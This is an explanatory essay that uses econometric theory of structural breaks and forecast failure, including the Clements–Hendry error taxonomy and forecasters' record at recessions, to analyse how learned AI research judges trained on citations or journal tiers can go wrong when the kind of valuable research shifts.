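# Structural breaks and forecast failure as a model for learned research judgment

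## Research judgment as forecasting, and what a structural break is

In econometrics, the branch of statistics that deals with economic data, a structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a data series. A model fitted before the break no longer describes the data that follow, and its forecasts can stay wrong for years even though the model has not changed. Inflation, output and unemployment have all had such breaks, so economists have had to learn which breaks harm forecasts, how to detect them and what to do afterwards.

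AI researchers have recently begun training models to forecast how well a research idea will turn out, based on earlier research and its results. Such a model is a learned research judge, and its target is whatever it learns to predict, such as citations, a gain on a benchmark, or the standing of a journal. If the kind of work that scores well on the target changes, the judge is in the same position as an economic model built before a recession. The practical question is whether anyone can notice the change soon enough to alter which research gets done.

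### Choosing a project is a forecast

A group with one year of staff time and two ideas must choose before either has produced a result. People may explain the choice by theory, curiosity or taste, but if they want the year to be productive, they are predicting that one idea will yield more than the other. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that choosing among untested ideas is becoming the bottleneck in science, since AI systems can now generate plausible ideas in large numbers.

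People do not make the choice very consistently. Gong and his co-authors cite a pooled figure of 0.17 for agreement between peer reviewers across 48 studies, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) ran a small pilot in which ten people saw a project's goal, its results and two possible next steps, one from the project's own authors and one from a similar paper. People picked the authors' own next step in 58 of 95 answers (61%).

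Learning to forecast from past data also requires regularities to learn. Castle, Hendry and Miller write that for econometric models to forecast successfully, the system must have regularities and those regularities must be informative. Research seems to meet these conditions to some degree, since the more accurate learned judges pick the more cited of two papers about four times in five.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained judges of this kind, and their work shows the whole loop from old projects to new choices. They define the potential impact of a paper p as

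I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + … + E[c_N(p)],

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations in year t after publication and E is the expected value. (In the formal definition N grows without limit; in practice they stop at a finite horizon.) This is a forecast by construction, and an expectation always belongs to a date. What one should have expected of a paper in 2015 may differ from what one should expect of the same paper now.

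The past projects in the loop are 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024, and the recorded outcomes are their citation counts. Raw counts favour older papers and busy fields, so Tong and his co-authors paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same time. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. That left 720,341 pairs, 598,426 of them from physics.

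In training, a language model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of the two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

Scores for new ideas come from a tournament. A second model reads a recent paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each idea with every other. An idea's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so in a group of five, an idea that wins three of its four comparisons scores 0.75. The scores then become the reward for training the second model, so the judge's forecasts influence which ideas people see.

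The final step is choosing an idea to pursue, which the experiment did not complete because nobody carried out the proposed research. A laboratory that relied on such a judge would assign staff and computing to the top-scoring idea, and the outcome would eventually join the record used to train the next judge.

Gong and his co-authors ran a shorter version of the same loop with a different prediction target. They reduced published social science articles to the research question and its theoretical framing, and trained models to predict which of four journal tiers each one had appeared in.

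### Stationarity, regimes and forecast failure

A judge trained on past outcomes relies on new outcomes coming from the same process. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity. Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Modelling our Changing World*, define a series as stationary if its mean and variance are finite and the same at every date. Strictly, the link between two values must also depend only on how far apart they are. In a stationary series, the dates of the observations hardly matter, and one long stretch looks much like another.

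Most economic and social series are not like this. Castle and Hendry trace this to two sources. Some series wander because each value is the last one plus a small new shock. Others jump to a new level, as when the British birth rate dropped after the contraceptive pill arrived. Only the jump is a structural break. A wandering series can follow the same rule throughout, and forecasting that the next value will equal the last one works as well at the end of the series as at the beginning.

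A regime is the period between two structural breaks, and within it the past is a fair guide to the future. The forecast origin is the date of the latest data the forecaster can use. For a learned judge, this is the date of its newest training outcome. The training papers in Tong et al. end in 2024, but their citations kept accumulating until someone counted them, so the forecast origin is the date of the count.

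Forecast failure means errors much larger than the model's past accuracy would suggest. If a model's errors have typically been about 0.3, an error of 0.4 is ordinary and an error of 1.5 is a failure. But an error of 1.5 would be ordinary for a model that is usually off by 2. The Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* gives the example of the Bank of England, which in November 2021 forecast inflation of 3.4% for the end of 2022, when the actual figure turned out to be 9.2%.

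### Four kinds of change

Breaks differ in which part of the process changes. A simple model that Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, uses in his lecture slides is enough to keep them apart. Written around its long-run mean m, it is

y(t) = m + ρ(y(t−1) − m) + e(t),

where y(t) is this month's value, ρ is the persistence (the share of last month's deviation from the mean that carries over) and e(t) is random noise with standard deviation σ. The long-run variance is σ²/(1 − ρ²). With m = 1, ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, the series averages 1 and has a standard deviation of about 0.35.

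A change in m is a location shift. Suppose m falls from 1 to 0 just after a month in which the value was 1. The expected values for the following months are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on towards 0, but a model that still contains m = 1 keeps forecasting a return to 1, so its forecasts tend to be too high.

A slope measures how much the series changes with another variable. Suppose a project's payoff is 1 + 0.4(x − 2), where x is the number of people on the project and the average team has two. If the slope drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the old model predicts 1.8 for a four-person project instead of 1.2, and 0.6 for a one-person project instead of 0.9. Over all projects these errors cancel, as long as the average team stays at two. They do not cancel when x is time, because x then only increases. If payoffs had been growing by 0.05 a month and growth slows to 0.01, the old model's forecast for a year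 ahead is 0.48 too high. The Economics Observatory shows a similar error in forecasts of British productivity, which for years after the financial crisis of 2007–09 assumed a return to the earlier growth rate.

Doubling σ from 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't change the best forecast for next month, but it makes the stated uncertainty too small. A band of ±0.6 around the forecast used to contain about 95% of outcomes and now contains about 68%. Variance can also fall. Hansen estimates that the error variance for US output growth was 14.8 before 1983 and 4.9 after it, so a forecaster who missed that change would have overstated the uncertainty.

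Finally, persistence can change. Suppose ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while m stays at 1. After a month at 2, the old model forecasts 1.5 and the right forecast is 1.9. After a month at 0, the old model forecasts 0.5 and the right forecast is 0.1. The errors again cancel on average, but 53% of a surprise now remains after six months, compared with less than 2% before. Hansen writes the model with a fixed intercept in place of the mean, and the mean is then the intercept divided by 1 − ρ. An intercept of 0.5 gives a mean of 1 when ρ is 0.5 and a mean of 5 when ρ is 0.9, so a change in persistence can also cause a large location shift.

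### Two types of research and one judge

Suppose the average monthly payoff of type A research follows the equation above with m = 1, ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, and type B research has a payoff of 0.4 every month. A learned judge trained on a long record from this regime has all of these numbers right. Suppose also that enough other groups work on both types for the judge to have last month's payoffs for both. Each month, it funds the type with the higher forecast.

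The judge's forecast for A is 0.5 + 0.5y(t−1), which exceeds B's 0.4 whenever last month's payoff from A was above −0.2. In the first regime, −0.2 is about three and a half standard deviations below A's mean, so the judge correctly funds A almost every month.

At the break, the long-run mean of A falls to 0, perhaps because the easy gains have gone, and nobody tells the judge. B is now better by 0.4 a month on average. A judge that knew the new mean would fund A in about 1% of months, after an unusually good result. The old judge still applies its threshold of −0.2, which is now a little over half a standard deviation below A's mean, so it funds A in about 72% of months.

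A break harms decisions most when it changes how the options rank. If m had dropped from 1 to 0.6, the judge's forecasts would have been too high month after month, but A would still have been the better choice in most months. Similarly, in the pairs of papers that Tong and his co-authors built, a fall in citations that hits a whole field equally doesn't change a pair's label. Only shifts between kinds of work within the field can therefore mislead a judge trained on such pairs.

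### Where the comparison is loose

The example treats a research field like an economy. The payoff of type A stands in for inflation or output growth, the judge for the central bank's model, and the funding decision for the policy based on the forecast. A real judge is a large language model, in which no single number corresponds to m, and real projects do not fall neatly into two types. One could relax these simplifications, but three other differences are more fundamental.

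The payoff is a proxy. Official statistics have errors too, but they are meant to measure the quantity the forecaster cares about. Gong and his co-authors state that journal tier stands in for a field's evaluation and is not the true quality of the work. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) combines seven measures into one index, with citations weighted at 29.5% and journal impact at 15.3%. In the regressions behind it, which use 998 papers in quantum physics, the other six measures account for 74% of the variation in citation impact but only 17% of the variation in journal impact. Two reasonable proxies can evidently diverge. A break in citation habits might then look like a break in the science. A real change in what is worth doing might also leave the proxy unchanged for a while, and the judge's measured accuracy would then stay high while its advice got worse.

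By most measures, it also takes years to learn how valuable a piece of research was. This delay between choosing the research and knowing its value is the outcome lag. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) scores a topic after three years and counts it as a champion if its literature has at least tripled and reached 100 records, which about one topic in 70 achieves. Because this rule measures growth in writing, a topic that is merely fashionable can qualify. Tong and his co-authors acknowledge that some papers gather few citations at first and become influential much later. Trehan and Chopra avoid the wait by checking models against the next step that a project's authors recommended, but this measures agreement with the authors, not the value of the research.

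The example changes if payoffs reach the judge a year late. The judge's latest payoff from A is then twelve months old and has almost no bearing on the forecast (0.5 to the twelfth power is about 0.0002), so the judge forecasts 1 for A every month. For twelve months after the break, the judge sees no outcomes from the new regime. Starting from an ordinary month, A returns about 1 in total over that year, while B would have returned 4.8.

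The most awkward difference is that research outcomes exist only for work that somebody did, whereas output growth comes out every quarter whatever the central bank forecast. A bail court's decisions limit its data in the same way, because it learns whether a defendant fails to return only if it released the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this situation. Tong and his co-authors trained on posted papers, and even the lowest tier in the data of Gong and his co-authors consists of published articles, so neither judge's data covers the ideas that everyone passed over.

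Suppose that no other group works on type A, and that the judge has learned that A's mean payoff is 0 and moved all its funding to B. If A's mean then went back up to 1, there would be no payoffs from A to show it. A judge in use can therefore detect, after a delay, that a type it funds has stopped producing payoffs, but not that a type it doesn't fund would now produce them.

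## Why a change in the average does the most damage

In the example of the two types of research, only the long-run mean of type A changed, and the judge went on overrating A indefinitely. Changes in the other numbers do less harm to forecasts. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory in the 1990s that explains why, and they give a non-technical account of it in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008). They were responding to a run of British forecasting failures. Forecasters had not foreseen the high inflation and weak growth of the 1970s, the surge in consumer spending in the mid-1980s, or the severity of the early 1990s recession.

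Clements and Hendry dropped the textbook assumptions that the forecaster has the correct model and that the economy keeps following it. They assumed instead that the economy shifts at unexpected times, that the data are inaccurate, and that the model is wrong in ways the forecaster does not know. They then split the forecast error into parts and asked whether each part averages zero. A part that averages zero makes forecasts less precise by pushing them up in some months and down in others, while any other part is a bias that pushes them the same way every time.

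### Splitting one forecast error

Call the forecast origin T. Up to T, type A has long-run mean m and persistence ρ. From the next month on they are m′ and ρ′, so the payoff is

y(T+1) = m′ + ρ′(y(T) − m′) + e(T+1).

The forecaster has only estimates of the old values, m̂ and ρ̂, and a first reading ŷ(T) of the latest payoff, which may contain a mistake. The forecast is therefore

m̂ + ρ̂(ŷ(T) − m̂).

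The error is the payoff minus the forecast, so a negative error means that the forecast was too high. A perfect model of the old regime would have forecast m + ρ(y(T) − m). The payoff differs from that by

(1 − ρ′)(m′ − m) + (ρ′ − ρ)(y(T) − m) + e(T+1),

and the perfect forecast differs from the forecaster's own by

(1 − ρ̂)(m − m̂) + (ρ − ρ̂)(y(T) − m) + ρ̂(y(T) − ŷ(T)).

These six terms add up exactly to the forecast error.

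| Source of error | Term | Average | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the long-run mean | (1 − ρ′)(m′ − m) | Not zero | −0.5 |
| Shift in persistence | (ρ′ − ρ)(y(T) − m) | Zero if the series starts, on average, at m | ±0.07 |
| Error in the estimated mean | (1 − ρ̂)(m − m̂) | About zero, unless the model missed an earlier break | ±0.03 |
| Error in the estimated persistence | (ρ − ρ̂)(y(T) − m) | About zero | ±0.03 |
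| Mismeasured starting point | ρ̂(y(T) − ŷ(T)) | Zero if readings err equally in both directions | ±0.05 |
| Noise | e(T+1) | Zero | ±0.30 |

The last column shows each source on its own, with the mean falling from 1 to 0 or persistence rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The estimates come from 100 months of data, and the first reading is off by 0.1.

Only the shift in the mean is certain to bias the forecast, but two other terms can. If an earlier break went unnoticed, the estimated mean blends two regimes and is wrong even without a new break. The starting point causes a bias if its errors are mostly in one direction. This could easily happen to a research judge, because the newest papers have had the least time to gather citations. If the judge consistently underestimates recent payoffs, its forecasts will be too low as well.

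Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, give a version for several series at once, with eleven terms. The extra terms cover omitted influences, other mistakes in the model's form, and products of two small errors. Hendry (2011), in *Mathematical Models and Economic Forecasting*, illustrates the single-series case. Ericsson (2016), in *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, records his interview with Hendry, who sorts the sources of forecast error into nine. A model has unobserved terms, observed variables and fixed terms such as the mean, and the forecaster can estimate each of these badly, specify it wrongly or fail to anticipate a change in it. Hendry calls a change in the fixed terms "the fundamental problem in economic forecasting".

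### Why a wrong model often forecasts tolerably

Suppose a judge ignores persistence and forecasts a payoff of 1 for type A every month. This model is misspecified, because last month's payoff carries information. Its typical error is 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the correct model, but its error was just as large before the forecast origin, so this is not forecast failure. Clements and Hendry point out that misspecification alone cannot cause forecast failure, because if nothing changes, a model forecasts about as well on average as it fitted the past.

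Imprecise estimates matter even less here. With 100 months of data, the two estimation errors together raise the typical forecast error from 0.300 to 0.303.

Missing information works the same way. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2005) shows that using only some of the relevant information makes forecasts less accurate, but not biased. The judges that Tong and his co-authors trained read titles, abstracts and dates, but have no information about the authors' reputation or the size of their laboratory, both of which may affect citations. Such gaps lower accuracy by a steady amount as long as the average of the omitted influences stays the same.

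Clements and Hendry conclude that if location shifts (changes in the mean) during the forecast period cause most failures, no test on past data can reveal a failure in advance. Similarly, when a judge is tested on papers from the same regime as its training papers, its accuracy reflects the errors that cancel, but not the error that a future location shift would cause.

A change in persistence is hard to notice for a related reason. In the table, the change in ρ is multiplied by the distance between the latest payoff and the mean. If that payoff equals the mean of 1, the term is zero however much ρ has changed. In other months the term is positive about as often as negative. If ρ rises permanently from 0.5 to 0.7, the typical error rises only from 0.300 to 0.312. If ρ rises to 0.9, the typical error eventually reaches 0.41. A careful forecaster would notice that in time, even though the errors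 still average zero.

Clements and Hendry simulated a more extreme case with two linked series. They changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, in a way that left the long-run means unchanged. In their plots, the result looks almost identical to a series with no break. When they moved only the long-run means, by three standard deviations, the break was obvious.

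### The months after the break

The judge's forecast for type A is 0.5 plus half of last month's payoff, so it gives equal weight to the old mean and the latest evidence. The table shows the average path after m falls from 1 to 0, starting from a month in which the payoff was 1.

| Months after the break | Forecast for A | Expected payoff of A | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | −0.5 |
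| 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.516 | 0.016 | −0.5 |
| Long run | 0.500 | 0 | −0.5 |

The judge lowers its forecast after each new payoff, but the payoff falls equally fast, so the gap between them never closes. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, derive the same result for a system of economic variables. One period after the break, the average error is as large as it was at the break.

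On this path the judge never switches to type B, because its forecast for A stays above 0.5 and B's payoff is 0.4. Noise sometimes pushes A's payoff below −0.2, which is why the judge in the earlier calculation funded B in about 28% of months. It returned to A once A's payoff recovered. If B's payoff were 0.6, the judge would switch in the fourth month. The lasting mistake is therefore to pass over alternatives with payoffs between 0 and 0.5, which are better than A now is but worse than the judge's forecast for A.

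Re-estimating the model helps slowly. Suppose the judge had 100 months of data before the break and recalculates A's mean every month, weighting all months equally and leaving ρ̂ at 0.5. After a year, its estimate of the mean has fallen only from 1 to 0.90. Its forecast for A on the average path takes 27 months to drop below 0.4. The later section "Correcting a model after a break" covers faster methods.

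The average error after a shift in the mean grows as forecasts look further ahead. For a forecast made at the break for h months later, Hendry and Mizon's formula reduces in this example to an average error of (1 − ρ′ to the power h) × (m′ − m). That is −0.5 for one month ahead, −0.875 for three and almost −1 for twelve. A research judge that waits a year for outcomes is forecasting twelve months ahead, where the latest payoff no longer pulls the forecast towards the new mean.

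### Models that return to an old equilibrium

Many economic models contain a long-run relationship, such as a normal ratio of spending to income, and forecast that any gap from it will gradually close. When the relationship itself changes, the models keep forecasting a return to the old one. Clements and Hendry therefore call them equilibrium-correction models. The older name, error-correction models, suggests that they correct their own mistakes. Clements and Hendry put most widely used forecasting models in this class, including standard models of financial volatility.

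Suppose money holdings and incomes both grow by 0.5% a quarter, and a tenth of any gap between money and its normal level relative to income closes each quarter. Then the normal level rises by 20%. When holdings are halfway to the new level, they are growing by about 1.5% a quarter. In a model that still uses the old level, they are 10% too high, so it forecasts that they will shrink by 0.5%. Once holdings reach the new level, the model forecasts a fall of 1.5% every quarter while they grow by 0.5%. The forecast is 2 percentage points too low throughout, and it has the wrong sign most of the time.

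Something similar happened in Britain, where a change in the law in 1984 led banks to pay interest on everyday accounts, giving people more reason to hold money in them. Clements and Hendry fitted a model of M1, the measure of money that includes these accounts, to data from 1964 to mid-1985, then used it to forecast one quarter ahead up to mid-1989. The model had been stable for almost a decade, but it predicted steady falls in inflation-adjusted M1 during the fastest rise on record, and almost all the outcomes lay outside its 95% intervals.

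Forecasts made once at the start for all four years were more accurate at most horizons than forecasts updated with each new quarter's data. The model treated each new figure as a larger excess over the normal level, whereas its forecasts for distant quarters returned to the usual growth rate, which had not changed.

Hendry describes another case in his interview with Ericsson. After the Building Societies Act of 1986 made credit easier to get, British consumers spent more than their incomes for about three years. The Treasury's models still used the earlier relationship between spending and income, and its forecasts went wrong in the same way. Hendry had helped develop that type of model, and he says the Treasury's poor forecasts were partly his fault.

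### When the change comes from outside

In the example, persistence and the mean are separate numbers, so one can change without the other. In Hansen's version, which has a fixed intercept, a change in persistence also moves the mean. Castle, Doornik and Hendry state in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* that, in general, a long-run mean can shift because the intercept changes, because persistence changes in a series whose mean isn't zero, or for both reasons.

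Hendry and Mizon apply this to outside variables, which a forecaster uses as inputs without modelling them, such as commodity prices or exchange rates. Suppose that

y(t) = ρy(t−1) + λz(t) + e(t),

where z is an outside variable with mean μ. In research, y might be the payoff from a field and z the computing power available to it. The long-run mean of y is then λμ/(1 − ρ). The equation has no intercept, so a change in persistence might look harmless, but it moves the mean of y whenever μ isn't zero.

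They simulated this with λ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, and raised ρ from 0.5 to 0.75. When z averaged 0, the outcomes stayed within the forecast intervals. When z averaged 5, the forecasts failed badly, even though the forecaster had the right equation for the old regime and the exact future values of z. The change had doubled the long-run mean from 10 to 20, so even the first forecast was 2.5 too low on average.

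Leaving z out of the model made little difference to the failure. The omission adds a bias of its own only if the mean of z shifts, and that bias equals λ times the shift. If λ is 1, the mean of z rises from 5 to 7 and nothing else changes, a model without z forecasts too low by 2 on average. A forecaster who includes z usually has to forecast it, and including it reduces the bias only if the average forecast of z is closer to 7 than 5 is. An average forecast of 6 reduces the bias to 1, but an average forecast of 10 makes the model's forecasts too high by 3.

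The British money model left out the interest rate on M1 itself. This omission was harmless for years because the rate was zero, but it caused the model to fail after the law changed and M1 began to pay interest. The model does not break down if the forecaster adds that rate, so whether a structural break occurs depends partly on the model.

When z also has to be forecast, the taxonomy grows to 19 terms. Hendry and Mizon count about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ ways an error could arise from them, and conclude that tracing its source must be nearly impossible. Their count treats the same terms in a different order as a different case. Ignoring order leaves 524,287 combinations, which hardly weakens the conclusion. A forecaster can tell from a run of errors in the same direction that some average is wrong, but not which one.

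### Reservations

The formula for the forecast error is arithmetic, so it holds however often each kind of change occurs. The claim that location shifts cause most forecast failures in practice is empirical. Much of the evidence for it in this report comes from simulations and British cases by the researchers who proposed the theory. The cases are persuasive because the errors ran in the same direction for years, which rarely happens by chance.

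When the mean and persistence both change, the split of the error between them is also not unique, as Hendry acknowledges for decompositions of this kind. Suppose that type A's mean falls from 1 to 0 and its persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the same month, after a payoff of 1. The next forecast is too high by 0.1 on average, and the formula above attributes all of this to the mean. An equally correct version measures the payoff's distance from the new mean instead of the old one, and attributes −0.5 to the mean and +0.4 to persistence.

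The theory also fits sudden breaks better than slow ones, and Clements and Hendry say in their 2010 chapter that gradual drift may not suit its assumptions. If A's mean fell by 0.02 a month, the judge's average error would be −0.1 after ten months and −0.5 after fifty. The final damage would be the same as from a sudden fall of the same total size, but the change would not be visible in any single month.

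The usual measure of accuracy, the mean squared error, creates a more practical problem because it mixes noise with bias. It is the average of the squared forecast errors, and it equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. After the break, the judge's mean squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.34. If an evaluator averages over 60 months before the break and six after it, the figure is 0.11. Its square root, the typical error, is 0.34 instead of 0.30. That looks like a slightly worse model, although the last six forecasts were too high by 0.5 on average.

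Even the ranking of two models can depend on how the evaluator expresses the forecasts. *Comment on "Economic Forecasting in a Changing World"* (Ericsson, 2008) examines how mean squared errors can mislead, and in the interview Ericsson gives an example of two models of the crude oil price. One model's mean squared error was more than four times the other's when he scored forecasts of the price level, but less than half the other's when he scored the price changes that the same forecasts implied.

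Scoring forecasts on month-to-month changes hides a constant bias after the first month, and a location shift produces this kind of bias. Suppose two forecasters each predict the next four months at once. The first is too high by 1 every month, and the second is wrong by 0.5, alternately too high and too low. On levels, their mean squared errors are 1 and 0.25. On changes, the first forecaster gets the opening change wrong by 1 and the other three exactly right, for a mean squared error of 0.25. The second is wrong by 0.5 once and by 1 three times, for a mean squared error of 0.81.

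Clements and Hendry showed that comparisons of this kind are safe only when forecasting a single variable one step ahead. That covers the judge in the example but not a forecast of a paper's citations over several years.

For a research judge, the most important reservation is that its choices can be bad even when its forecast errors average zero. In the earlier example of team size, a project's payoff was 1 + 0.4(x − 2) for a team of x people, and the average team had two. Suppose the slope changes from 0.4 to −0.1, so that small teams now do better. A one-person project is now worth 1.1 and a four-person project 0.8, but the old model still predicts 0.6 and 1.8. Whenever two projects differ in team size, it recommends the wrong one. Its errors over all projects still average zero, so a laboratory that checked only the average error would find nothing wrong. Clements and Hendry warn in the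 2010 chapter that changes of this kind can seriously distort economic policy even when forecasts remain accurate.

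## Economic forecasters' record at recessions

A recession is a fall in a country's output that lasts for months or years. Growth often returns to its old average afterwards, so a recession is not always a structural break. But during a recession, a model fitted to ordinary years forecasts too much growth, just as the judge overrated type A after its mean fell. Recessions are useful for studying such errors because there have been hundreds, and forecasters recorded their predictions before, during and after each one.

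### What forecasters predicted

Much of the evidence comes from Consensus Economics, a London firm that surveys forecasters at banks, companies and public agencies each month. It asks how much output will grow in the current calendar year and the next, and publishes the average answer. Each year's growth therefore has 24 average forecasts, the first from January of the year before.

Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared these averages with the outcomes. A single country has too few recessions for reliable statistics, so he pooled 63 countries and counted a recession whenever inflation-adjusted output fell over a calendar year. Loungani and Trehan (2002) summarise his results up to 1999 in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*. In April of the year before each recession, the average forecast was for growth in 70 of 72 cases, the exceptions being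 Russia and Ukraine in 1996. In October of the recession year, forecasters were still predicting growth in 22 cases. Loungani (2000) had called the record of failure "virtually unblemished" in an earlier version of the study, *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts*.

An, Jalles and Loungani repeated the exercise for 1992 to 2014 in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). Their data cover 63 countries and 1,306 yearly outcomes, of which 153 (12%) were recessions. In the table, a recession counts as forecast if the average growth forecast was below zero, and the error is actual growth minus forecast growth.

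| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Average error in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | −5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | −4.82 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | −2.01 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | −0.41 |

By October of the year before the recession, forecasters had lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but the average forecast was still almost five percentage points too high.

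Forecasters' record looks better from 2008 onwards. By April of the recession year, they had forecast 59 of 83 recessions, compared with 25 of 70 before 2008. However, 40 of those 83 recessions happened in 2009, when a bad year was easy to predict by April.

The IMF's forecasts for the same countries were nearly identical, with 6 recessions forecast in April of the year before and 81 in April of the year itself. Its record over a wider set of countries is worse. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a count by the economist Andrew Brigden showing that the IMF had foreseen fewer than a quarter of all downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year they happened.

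### The Great Recession and the inflation of 2021–22

Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, reviewed forecasts by the research staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In October 2007 they forecast growth of 2.6% for 2008. Based on forecasters' errors from 1986 to 2006, the outcome should have been within 1.3 points of that forecast 70% of the time. Output fell by 3.3%, so the forecast was 5.9 points too high. Their April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 points too low, compared with a usual margin of 0.7 points, and so missed more than six million unemployed people.

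The staff's published probabilities were also wrong. Until autumn 2008, the staff put the chance of a recession as deep as the actual one at 15% or less. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as in countries that went on to have depressions. Adding the link between share prices and depressions to the calculation raised the probability to about half. Barro's evidence came from other countries' histories, and the US data from the preceding calm decades contained nothing like it.

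The errors continued in the recovery. Lansing and Pyle found that the Federal Reserve's policy committee underestimated the downturn and then repeatedly overpredicted the speed of the recovery that began in June 2009, according to FA Magazine. In *Can Economists Forecast the Future?*, Castle and Hendry show that a standard model forecasting British output just one quarter ahead missed both the fall and the upswing.

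Inflation forecasts erred in the opposite direction. The Bank of England's forecast for the end of 2022 was almost six percentage points too low, and the European Central Bank made a similar error, forecasting 3.2% in December 2021 when the outcome was 9.2%. In an Economics Observatory article, Castle and Hendry accept that little could be done before the shock to energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They criticise forecasts that stay wrong after a shift has become visible. In August 2022 they and their colleagues estimated that British inflation would reach 12.5%, assuming that wages would rise as much as prices. Wages rose only about 80% as much and inflation reached about 10%, so the estimate was too high, but they had not treated the rise as brief.

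Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at its request in 2024. He found that other central banks had made similar errors and recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios as well as a central forecast. Scenarios are useful if the main danger is a shift that no single forecast can include, but they do not explain why forecasters are slow to respond once a shift has begun.

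### Why the warnings came late or not at all

Forecasters may miss recessions for several reasons, which would lead to different mistakes. An and colleagues list poor information, weak incentives and a reluctance to revise, but do not claim to know the cause. Loungani and Trehan add that recessions are rare. Another possible reason is that models are pulled towards an old average, as the previous section described.

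| Explanation | A year before the recession | Once it has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Recessions are rare and unpredictable | No warning | Immediate revision |
| Information arrives late | No warning | A delay, then a correction |
| A lone wrong call costs more than a shared one | Little warning, even from forecasters who are worried | Slow revision, because each forecaster waits for the others |
| Models pull back to trend | No warning | Repeated forecasts of a return to normal growth |

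Recessions are rare, so even the best forecast can miss them. Dovern and Jannsen (2015), in *Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle*, use a small model in which recessions strike at random. Suppose that growth is normally 2.5%, that a recession lowers it by 4 points, and that the chance of a recession next year is 10%. The best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, 2.5 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.1%. This is 0.4 points too low in an ordinary year and 3.6 points too high in a recession, and the errors average zero. The forecast is the same every year, so it never gives warning of a recession.

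In this example, the best forecast falls below zero only if the chance of a recession exceeds 62.5%. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 40% should predict growth of 0.9%, which the studies above would count as a missed recession. Average errors are a fairer test than these counts, and a forecast made the April before that was almost six points too high allowed very little for the risk of a recession.

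Forecasters could instead ignore recessions and predict 2.5% every year. They would be right on average in ordinary years and 4 points too high in recessions, with an overall error of −0.4. Dovern and Jannsen studied 19 advanced economies from 1990 to 2013 and found an overall error of about −0.4. The best forecast in the model would be too low in years of steady expansion. Actual forecasts for those years had no significant error when made up to a year ahead, and were slightly too high when made earlier. Forecasters behaved more like people who ignore recessions than like people who allow for a small chance of one.

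In recessions severe enough to make a whole year's growth negative, growth forecasts were 3 to 4 percentage points too high at the start. They began to improve only about three months in, and after a year they were still more than one point too high. The rarity of recessions cannot explain why these errors persisted after a recession had begun.

Forecasters can't avoid some delay in recognizing recessions because output figures appear months late and statisticians revise them. The first estimate of US growth in 2008 was only mildly negative, as Potter noted in a reply to readers, but later revisions lowered it to −3.3%. Some shocks also come without warning. The average forecast for US growth in 1991 stayed above 2% until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That month Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that people who thought a recession had already begun were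 almost certainly wrong. According to *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (Loungani, 2000), it had begun a month earlier.

Unforeseeable crises do not seem to be the main reason for forecasters' poor record at recessions. When An and colleagues removed the recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the pattern barely changed. Forecasters also had information they could have used before 2008. New York Fed staff understood the risk of a financial crisis from mid-2007 but did not fully connect it to output and jobs until 2008.

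An and colleagues also tested whether forecasters used their information promptly. If they do, each revision reflects only new information and can't be predicted from the one before. In their data, forecasters who had cut a forecast by one point between October and April cut it by another 0.35 points, on average, by the following October. The figure for the IMF was 0.21. In recession years alone, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero, which An and colleagues take as a sign that forecasters react faster in a crisis. But they still reacted late. Between April and October, they cut their predictions for recession years by about 1.6 points more than for other years, regardless of their earlier revisions.

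The average forecast can change gradually even when no individual forecaster is stubborn. Suppose 20 forecasters each see a different, unreliable sign of trouble. Each sensibly gives it little weight, so the average forecast barely moves, although the 20 signs together would be convincing. Dovern and Jannsen find that forecast errors shrink slowly, which fits theories of this kind. These theories explain slow responses to public news less well. Loungani and Rodriguez (2008), in *Economic Forecasts*, studied 14 major economies and found that forecasters were also slow to absorb news from abroad.

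Gary Shilling, a private forecaster, says in Euromoney's *A load of crystal balls* that most economists are "paid to be cheerleaders" and that whistle-blowers are unemployable. There is some statistical support for a milder claim, that forecasters stay close to the consensus. Gallo, Granger and Jeon, cited by Loungani and Trehan, found that individual forecasts in three countries closely followed the previous month's average. Such imitation can lead the whole group to settle on a number far from the outcome.

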